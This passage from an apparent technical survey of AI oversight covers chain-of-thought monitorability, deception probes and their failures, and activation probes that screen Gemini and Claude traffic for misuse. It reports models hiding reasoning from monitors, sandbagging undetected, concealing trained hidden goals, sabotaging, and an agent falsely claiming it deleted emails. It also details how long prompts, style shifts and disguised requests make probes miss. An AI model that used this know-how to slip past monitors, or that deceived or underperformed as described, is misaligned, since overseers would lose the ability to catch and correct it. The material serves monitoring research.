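| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time without a trace (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the trace followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
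| The same, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from the trace, after instructions to evade the monitor (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The first row matters most for METR's argument, because a model has to leave evidence in its reasoning trace only when it needs the trace to do the task. Astra can do much more without a trace, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

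In OpenAI's ordinary tests, where nobody asked the model to hide anything, Astra's traces were less revealing than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra's traces were shorter, and some were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared traces of equal length. It remained in two tests where Astra's answers shifted under an outside influence but its traces gave reasons that looked independent. The hint test found the same failure in 2025.

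When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning traces caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. A second monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

Seeing a model's actions doesn't help a monitor catch every kind of misconduct. A model that deliberately scores badly on a test looks much like one that can't do better. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI's production monitor, which sees both traces and actions, caught almost none of the deliberate failures by either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch such behaviour if a model tried to hide it.

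METR's main finding still held in the hardest case. OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it worked on programming tasks. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. It solved some of them, but a monitor with access to its traces and actions always detected this. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

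A trace can even make a monitor worse. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI doesn't say how many records there were or why this happened. Extra information can't hurt a reader who interprets it perfectly, so the monitor must have misread the traces, perhaps by accepting the model's justification. AISI also warns that models from one family may share blind spots. In OpenAI's broader tests, though, monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than those that saw only the actions, so an overseer would have to compare monitoring with and without the trace on the kind of case they care about.

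### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of reasoning traces. If so, keeping the traces out of the reward wasn't enough to keep them useful for oversight. Astra's control over its traces increased during reinforcement learning, which didn't happen with earlier models, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause in September.

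OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without a reasoning trace. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. These abilities are only indirect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI expects them to make larger models harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reached a similar conclusion from AISI's own pre-release tests of models.

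Architecture could have more effect in future on what reasoning traces leave out. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which can run the same layers several times before producing a token. The experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until no readable reasoning remained. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its traces.

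### Keeping the trace out of the reward

These results support a general rule that developers shouldn't calculate reward from an indicator they still want to rely on, whether it is a trace or a probe score. Rewarding a confession for its accuracy is a partial exception, because an honest denial can receive as much reward as an honest admission. By contrast, a model can always avoid a penalty for stating bad intentions by leaving them unstated. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the opportunity to read traces fragile and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid "strong optimization pressure" directly on traces, which is a narrower aim than a complete ban.

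A developer that follows the rule sometimes rewards misconduct it knows about. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 training episodes. The scoring catches 40 of these, and the traces reveal another 50. If the traces don't affect the reward, those 50 episodes receive full reward, and training reinforces the cheating.

The developer can still use the traces to find and repair the flaw in the scoring. After the repair, the cheat fails whether or not the trace mentions it, so the model gains nothing by leaving it out. Some pressure to omit cheats remains, because developers can't repair flaws they haven't found, but it is much weaker than the pressure from penalizing every revealing trace. The method also takes work, and it fails when no better scoring exists. For example, a developer can't easily design a test that detects whether a model could have scored higher.

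The rule also prevents a developer from responding to short traces like Astra's by directly rewarding longer or clearer ones. A model rewarded for clarity could learn to write a clear account that has little to do with its reasoning. OpenAI is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment, and METR suggests studying whether training on paraphrased traces would help traces keep their ordinary meaning.

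To enforce the rule, a developer also has to check every grader in a large training system for access to the trace. OpenAI discovered its accidental grading of traces only after building a tool to search past training runs for it. Redwood Research warns against focusing only on such accidents, because training on outputs, or on text from older models with less revealing traces, may do more damage than a small amount of accidental grading.

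## Probes trained to detect deception

A probe can score an answer for deception even if the model wrote no reasoning trace, because it works from the model's activations. In tests published in 2026, deception probes reached AUROCs above 0.99 on cases like those in their training data and fell below 0.2 on some others. An overseer therefore has to find out what a probe responds to before relying on its scores.

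### From activations to a score

For the activation vector h at one token, a linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The usual fitting method, *logistic regression*, chooses w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The weights define a direction, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it.

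Many current probes follow a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers give the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They leave out the last five tokens, so the training data might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the statement true or false. Since the statement is the same both times, only the instruction can cause a difference in the activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests including one where a model conceals insider trading.

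A probe scores each token in an answer, but the overseer needs one score for the whole answer. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compares four ways of combining token scores: the average, the maximum, the last token's score, and a weighted average. The choice matters when a lie is short. If 5 tokens of a 100-token answer score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.14 but the maximum is 0.9. But a single stray token can raise the maximum, and long transcripts contain more stray tokens.

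### Instructions, roles and fiction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B and varied the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes worked, while the facts explained only 2.5%. They conclude that such probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie.

A probe might also detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on answers that Gemma 3 models gave when told to be honest or to lie. In 29% to 41% of the examples where the model was told to lie, it seems to have answered correctly anyway. For the largest model, the probe distinguished honest answers from successful lies with an AUROC of 1.000 and from these failed lies with an AUROC of 0.998, so it responded to the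 instruction whether or not the model obeyed. Kumar notes that such a probe could still help find models operating under deceptive instructions. But overseers usually worry about lies that nobody requested, where there is no instruction to detect.

Role-play can also lead a probe to flag truthful answers as deceptive. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' tests, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation. When it truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX, the standard probe scored the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. On known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe, the probe's AUROC was 0.374.

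An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, but the scores are still informative, because reversing them would give 0.626. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score truthful answers as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. An overseer could correct for that bias, but only after recognising that the model is playing such a role. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made a similar correction, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They built a probe from the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" and reversed its expected direction because of their test results. To avoid such surprises, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* proposes training on elementary facts, such as city locations and chemical symbols, with answers that conflict with the instructions.

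### Changes of style

Kumar also tested whether probes still work when a model writes in an unusual style. He told four sizes of Gemma 3 to answer like a pirate, Shakespeare or a child, or in a formal, slangy, robotic, poetic or sarcastic way. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples.

| Model size (parameters) | AUROC, ordinary style | Average AUROC, eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
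| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Kumar's explanation is that the probes rely partly on small stylistic differences between honest and deceptive answers. A style instruction overwrites these differences, and larger models follow it more closely. But the smallest model's probe also did poorly, so robustness did not simply fall as model size increased.

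To fix this, Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. Their average AUROC there was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. He concludes that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data.

For the largest model, most of the recovery seems to have come from the change of layer rather than the extra training data. The probe that collapsed read layer 27, while the new one read layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles reached 0.921 on the same four test styles, so the extra data added 0.062. An overseer could benefit from both changes, but would need examples in varied styles to find out which layer works. The repaired probe may also still be detecting the instruction to lie, only more robustly.

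### One direction or several

Instructed lies are easy to produce, so a developer could train a probe on them. The probe could catch every other kind of deception if the model represented all deception along one direction. But if the model represents different kinds along different directions, a probe may miss any kind that was absent from its training data.

Kumar rejects the idea that a single direction represents deception, partly because of a test that reduced the activations to their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Probes limited to that component had AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five components reached 0.91 to 0.99. This is weak evidence against a single direction, because the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. Kumar's ordinary linear probes each use a single direction,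 and they scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

His transfer tests are more informative. The table shows AUROCs for the 27-billion model.

| Training data | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best on the test data didn't improve transfer on average. Reversing the scores would turn the 0.15 into 0.85, so the probe for factual questions carries a lot of information about MASK. But the same transfer gave 0.75 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so an overseer couldn't know whether to reverse the scores without some labelled MASK cases.

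Poor transfer doesn't prove that the model represents deception in several ways, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts. A probe that relies on one dataset's prompts would fail on the others even if the model represented all deception along a single direction.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found evidence that instructed and spontaneous lies partly share a representation. He compared lies that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B told under instruction with lies it told spontaneously in scenarios that gave it an incentive to lie. For each kind, he computed a direction by subtracting the average honest activations from the average deceptive ones. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

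The shared part also seems to influence behaviour. When Luikham steered the model away from the direction for instructed fabrication, about 97% of its spontaneous fabrications became honest answers, compared with 35% when he used random directions. The difference is large, but he had only a small number of spontaneous fabrications to test.

Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred better to instructed lies than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that finds them generalises better. He also mentions that a judge model labelled the spontaneous lies, and its errors may have made it harder for the probe to rely on features of one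 setting. Under either explanation, a developer who has examples of spontaneous lies should include them in the training data.

Natarajan and colleagues argue for using several directions to detect deception. They wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, although choosing after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. In a fairer test on new examples of each type, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types. However, the 16 probes were not all distinct. Their scores fell into four groups, and the scores of the six probes in one group had an average correlation of about 0.85.

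These results are consistent with a model having a few partly overlapping directions for deception. A single linear probe could then still be useful. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, they are 60 degrees apart, and a probe halfway between them has a cosine of 0.87 with each. A halfway probe fails when the directions are nearly opposite, as they may be for factual questions and MASK in Kumar's largest model. A developer could instead use a separate probe for each type of deception, but five probes that each flag 1% of honest answers could together flag up to 5%.

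### High AUROC, few lies caught

The false-alarm rate matters most when honest behaviour is common. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated everyday tasks in applications such as email and online shopping, under pressures such as a notice from an authority or a limit on searches. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but told the user that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A judge model found such misreports by comparing what the models told users with a record of their actions.

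Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe to detect false claims. The probe read the activations of a different open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from Gemini. Its scores therefore reflect what can be inferred from the transcripts, not Gemini's internal state. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, based on 37 deceptive and 295 other *trajectories* (complete runs of a task).

| False positives per neutral turn | Deceptive trajectories caught |
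|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

A probe can have an AUROC this high and still detect deception poorly at a strict threshold. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the plot's width, so a probe that caught no deception in that range and all of it at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

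The table also contains two units that an overseer must not combine. Dividing 56.8% by 2% suggests that a flag multiplies the odds of deception by 28, but the first figure counts trajectories and the second counts turns. An honest trajectory of 20 turns gives the probe 20 chances to raise a false alarm. If the turns were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

A flag would then multiply the odds of deception by only 1.7. If one trajectory in 100 were deceptive, a flagged one would have a 1.7% chance of being deceptive, while the mistaken calculation gives 22%.

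False alarms on turns in the same trajectory are unlikely to be independent, because whatever triggers one often remains in the conversation. With a 2% false positive rate per turn, between 2% and 40% of honest 20-turn trajectories could contain a flag. The share is 2% if every turn in the affected trajectories is flagged, and 40% if no trajectory has more than one flag.

The AUROC suggests that few honest trajectories crossed the 2% threshold. Any that did scored higher than the 43% of deceptive trajectories that the probe missed. If the AUROC compares whole trajectories, as the counts suggest, a value of 0.979 means that at most 4.9% of the honest ones were above the threshold. Either the false alarms were concentrated in a few trajectories, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold scored higher than turns in the honest trajectories. An overseer can measure the false alarm rate per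 trajectory directly, using honest trajectories of the same length as those the probe will monitor. The probe caught 21 of 37 deceptive trajectories, which is compatible with a true detection rate between about 41% and 71%.

A small mistake in setting a probe's threshold can greatly change its measured detection rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the detection rate was 73.2%.

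### Models trained to hide something

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also tested whether lie detectors work on models that learned to lie in training. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or may repeat it without representing it as false. The researchers therefore trained 13 models that wrote about a secret in their reasoning but denied it in their answers. One kind of model assumed that the user was female, chose French word endings to match, and denied knowing the user's gender.

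The table compares median results for three lie detectors. The first is Goldowsky-Dill's method. The second, a new "Did-You-Lie" probe, reads the model's activations while it answers a question about whether it has just lied. The third uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

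| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A judge model that read the reasoning traces reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which the trace revealed the secret.

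Goldowsky-Dill's method lost nearly all its balanced accuracy but kept an AUROC of 0.75. Its scores still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold had been set using ordinary chat responses and was in the wrong place. An overseer with some labelled cases could move the threshold and recover part of the loss. Still, Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might contribute to a wider audit. The researchers did not train the models to evade the detectors, and such training could make detection even harder.

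### A broader training set

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on far more varied data and got better results on many of the same models. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, and the dataset includes all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed by responding only to the first answer. Every lie in the dataset contradicts something stated earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact.

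Hidden goals are a much harder test, because the same denial can be true for one model and false for another. The researchers used seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "Yes" with its score for "No". If the denial was a lie, "Yes" would be a second lie, while "No" would be an admission. Subtracting one score from the other removes any bias that affects both answers equally.

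For five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The median for all eight was 0.908, clearly better than the 0.75 in the earlier study, though the comparison isn't exact because the two groups selected their test cases differently. The probe also had no advantage over a much simpler indicator, the probabilities that the models gave to "Yes" and "No", which had a median AUROC of 0.913.

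The probe did worst on a model trained to score badly at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it. When they added an example of the bad behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example could also have helped the probe in some other way. Cooney and colleagues had found that models of this kind wrote in their reasoning that they planned to underperform on 94% of new mathematics questions. So if the model does believe it has a hidden goal, that belief would have to appear only when it is doing mathematics.

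The eighth model secretly promoted a cloud provider, but only to business customers. When a business customer asked about this goal, the probe detected the model's false denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When a free user asked, the AUROC was 0.75. At a threshold with 2% false positives, the probe caught 2% of the denials to free users, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have missed nearly all of them.

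Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on sabotage. They gave models an ordinary task and a secret second task, and had the probes score each step. On SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated sabotage tasks, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the model's actions. On a second set, BashArena, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold of 1% false positives, where the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

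The probe could not have achieved this only by recognising the secret instruction, because innocent steps from before the sabotage counted as negatives. However, the researchers set each threshold on the same episodes they used for testing, which made conditions more favourable than in real use. The 1% false-alarm rate is per step, so the share of honest episodes with at least one false alarm could be much higher. The comparison doesn't include monitors that read the reasoning trace.

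Adding training data kept improving the probes, up to the full training set. Nearly all of that data is artificial, however, and a developer who discovers a new kind of deception may have only a few real examples of it.

### Training on a handful of real cases

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how well probes work when trained on only 1 to 10 positive examples. The probes used Gemma 2 9B's activations to recognise spam emails and Llama 3.3 70B's to detect dishonest answers to MASK questions. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). For the best five types of probe, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. The benefit almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

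Artificial copies of the positive examples, written by GPT-4o mini, also helped. Doubling the number of positives this way worked about as well as collecting twice as many real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many copies made the probes worse, apparently because they began to respond to GPT-4o mini's style.

A developer who has found three real lies should therefore train on them along with many honest transcripts, but the resulting probe may not catch other kinds of lie. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their email probes on spam text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate.

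## Misuse probes built for Gemini

A probe in a commercial product has to score every request, including kinds its builders never trained it on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Like deception probes, these read the model's activations, but the overseer uses them to find out whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack.

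Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop every attacker, so developers add a separate check. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because they look much like ordinary security work. A student may ask how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may ask for a review of code that contains a security flaw.

### Why a probe is cheap

A developer could send every prompt to a second language model and ask whether the prompt is malicious. If the second model is about as capable as the first, this can double the cost of running the product. A probe avoids most of that cost because it reuses activations the first model already computes.

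The Anthropic study *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computation a probe and a separate model each need, using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues also estimate that their probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model does.

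### Why long prompts defeat a probe

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. They tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, some of which contained a short attack request among a lot of code. The results depended mainly on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens.

The simplest method averages the scores. An *attention probe* instead learns two numbers for each token, a score s and a relevance a, and calculates a weighted average:

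prompt score = Σ exp(a) s / Σ exp(a)

The probe that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax takes the highest token score. Both MultiMax and the attention probe compute several scores in parallel, each with different learned weights, and add the results.

In a hypothetical example, an attack request has 100 tokens. The 30 tokens that reveal the attack score 4 each, and the other 70 score −1 each. The attention probe gives each revealing token 150 times the weight of any other token. A prompt score above 0 raises an alarm.

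| Method | Attack alone, 100 tokens | Same attack in 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.92 | −0.98 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In the long prompt, the 30 revealing tokens hardly affect the average. The attention probe fails for the same reason. It gives those tokens 150 times the normal weight, but the 900,000 other tokens still outweigh them. To raise an alarm, it would have to give them more than 7,500 times the normal weight, and training on short prompts doesn't require a ratio that high. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks, although they at one point describe its problem with long prompts as too many false alarms.

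The maximum token score isn't diluted, but a single stray token can raise it, as with deception probes. Suppose one ordinary token in a million scores above 0 by accident. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

Kramár and colleagues' main solution combines the two methods. Their probe calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. The short windows keep a long prompt from diluting the signal of an attack, and a stray high score usually gets averaged with lower ones. Cunningham and colleagues similarly average the scores of Anthropic's probe over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token can't flag a whole conversation.

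The other solution is to train on long prompts. This worked well for the attention probe but raised the training cost 22-fold, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training machines' memory.

### Error rates for each kind of shift

The table compares five probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same prompts and instructions for judging them. The first four rows give the share of harmless prompts that each method flagged, and the last five give the share of attacks that each method missed.

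| Test prompts | Average | Attention | Maximum | Windows | Attention, trained on long prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: ordinary, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 4.9% | 19.7% |
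| Attacks: short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Attacks: long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Attacks: spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks: known evasion methods | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Attacks: disguised by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 20.7% |

The window probe largely solves the problem of length, since it missed 3% of long attacks without training on long prompts. It missed 26% of attacks that develop over several turns, perhaps partly because the training data included only 41 of them. It also missed 42% of the disguised attacks, twice Flash's rate. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

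Some of these differences rest on few cases. The published rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 such conversations. If so, the gap between 11.5% and 4.9% is a difference of four conversations.

The best method depends on how a developer weighs false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. With those weights, Flash had an overall error of 2.04%, lower than the window probe's 2.64%, although the paper also describes its probes as better than language models. In an earlier version, a false alarm counted as fifty times as bad, and the window probe had the lower error, 0.88% compared with Flash's 1.32%.

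Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found variants of the maximum-based probe. The best had an overall error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the window probe's. This AlphaEvolve probe trained only on short prompts, but its success on long ones is less surprising because the scores that guided the search came partly from long prompts.

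The new designs may not help where a probe's training data already resemble its real traffic. On 12 public datasets without a large shift between training and test data, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs.

### Passing doubtful cases to a second model

When attacks are rare, most of a probe's flags can be false alarms. So developers often use a *cascade*, in which the probe scores everything and a classifier that needs more compute checks only some of it.

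The cost of a cascade, as a fraction of the cost of sending everything to the second classifier, is

relative cost = cost of first stage + share of traffic passed on

If a probe sends 5% of traffic to a second check, that check uses 5% of the compute it would need to check everything, and the probe itself adds almost nothing. This assumes that the flagged prompts are of average length. If they were twice as long, the second check would use about 10%, and a maximum-based probe could easily cause this by flagging long prompts too often.

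Anthropic's results show how much a cascade's cost depends on its first stage. In an early version, the first stage was a language model that cost a third as much to run as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. Relative to running the second stage on all traffic, the cascade cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, most of it from the first stage. A later version replaced that model with a probe, which passed on 5.5%, so the relative cost fell to about 0.055, matching the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

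False alarms at the first stage are acceptable because the second stage can correct them. Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 of a million requests are attacks. The probe flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless requests for the second classifier, which blocks 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless requests it receives.

| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
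| Passed on by the probe | 90 | 49,995 |
| Blocked by the second classifier | 81 | 500 |

The probe wrongly flags 49,995 requests, but only 500 users notice, or 0.05% of users with harmless requests. The 10 attacks that the probe misses never reach the second classifier, so even a perfect second classifier could block no more than 90. A developer should therefore set the probe's threshold low, which raises the cost of the second stage but lets fewer attacks through the first. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their early cascade, choosing a first-stage threshold that caught the vast majority of attacks from internal tests.

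Google's cascade instead has two thresholds, and Gemini judges only the prompts that score between them. The probe clears everything below the lower threshold and flags everything above the upper one. This saves more money, but Gemini can't correct a false alarm that scores above the upper threshold.

With well-chosen thresholds, this combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the lower figure is more consistent with the reported saving. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

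Using Flash less often could improve accuracy because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, as the results for long attacks suggest. Beyond a certain point, passing more prompts to Flash replaced correct decisions with incorrect ones. Alex McKenzie and colleagues had found a similar benefit in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), even when the language model in the cascade was less accurate than the probe. They also found that certain words made their probes wrongly flag harmless text, an error that a second classifier could catch.

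### Probes in products

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's successful deployment of cyber-misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't say which design Google chose or how often the probes raise false alarms on live traffic. Their study covers only prompts, so it doesn't show how well a probe would work on the model's answers.

Anthropic has published more about its own system, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and keeps scoring while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Combining them helps because their errors overlap less than the errors of two language-model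 classifiers do.

Anthropic tested the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally records a system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

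Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness. No tester found a method that worked on all the target questions, although experts outside the main testing programme had found such methods against the earlier version, which had no probe.

Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Google's results only partly support this. The window probe missed fewer attacks than Flash when the attacks used known evasion methods, but far more when another model had disguised them.

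Anthropic extended its probes to cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) reported that these probes flag possible misuse in real time, and Cyber Security News reported that there are six of them. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic warned that blocking traffic would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used probes and also restricted who could use the model, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of part of the model's system card.

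OpenAI, which also uses probes to monitor its own models' behavior, added activation classifiers to the products it built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. OpenAI says the classifiers cover sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Sol's cyber safeguards as a whole block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They also block some harmless work, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This makes each false alarm less disruptive, so the company can use a stricter threshold.

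All three companies replace their models often, and a probe fitted to one model's activations may not work on the next. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats this loss of accuracy after an update as a separate problem from a probe's performance in tests. A developer that keeps its labelled prompts can run them through the new model and fit a new probe, which takes little compute if the prompts are short. The developer would still have to repeat the tests on long prompts, conversations and disguised attacks.

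## Written descriptions of activations that contain false details

A probe measures one property, which its builders have to choose in advance. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns an activation into a short written description, so an overseer doesn't need to know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method, and Anthropic uses it when auditing new models before release.

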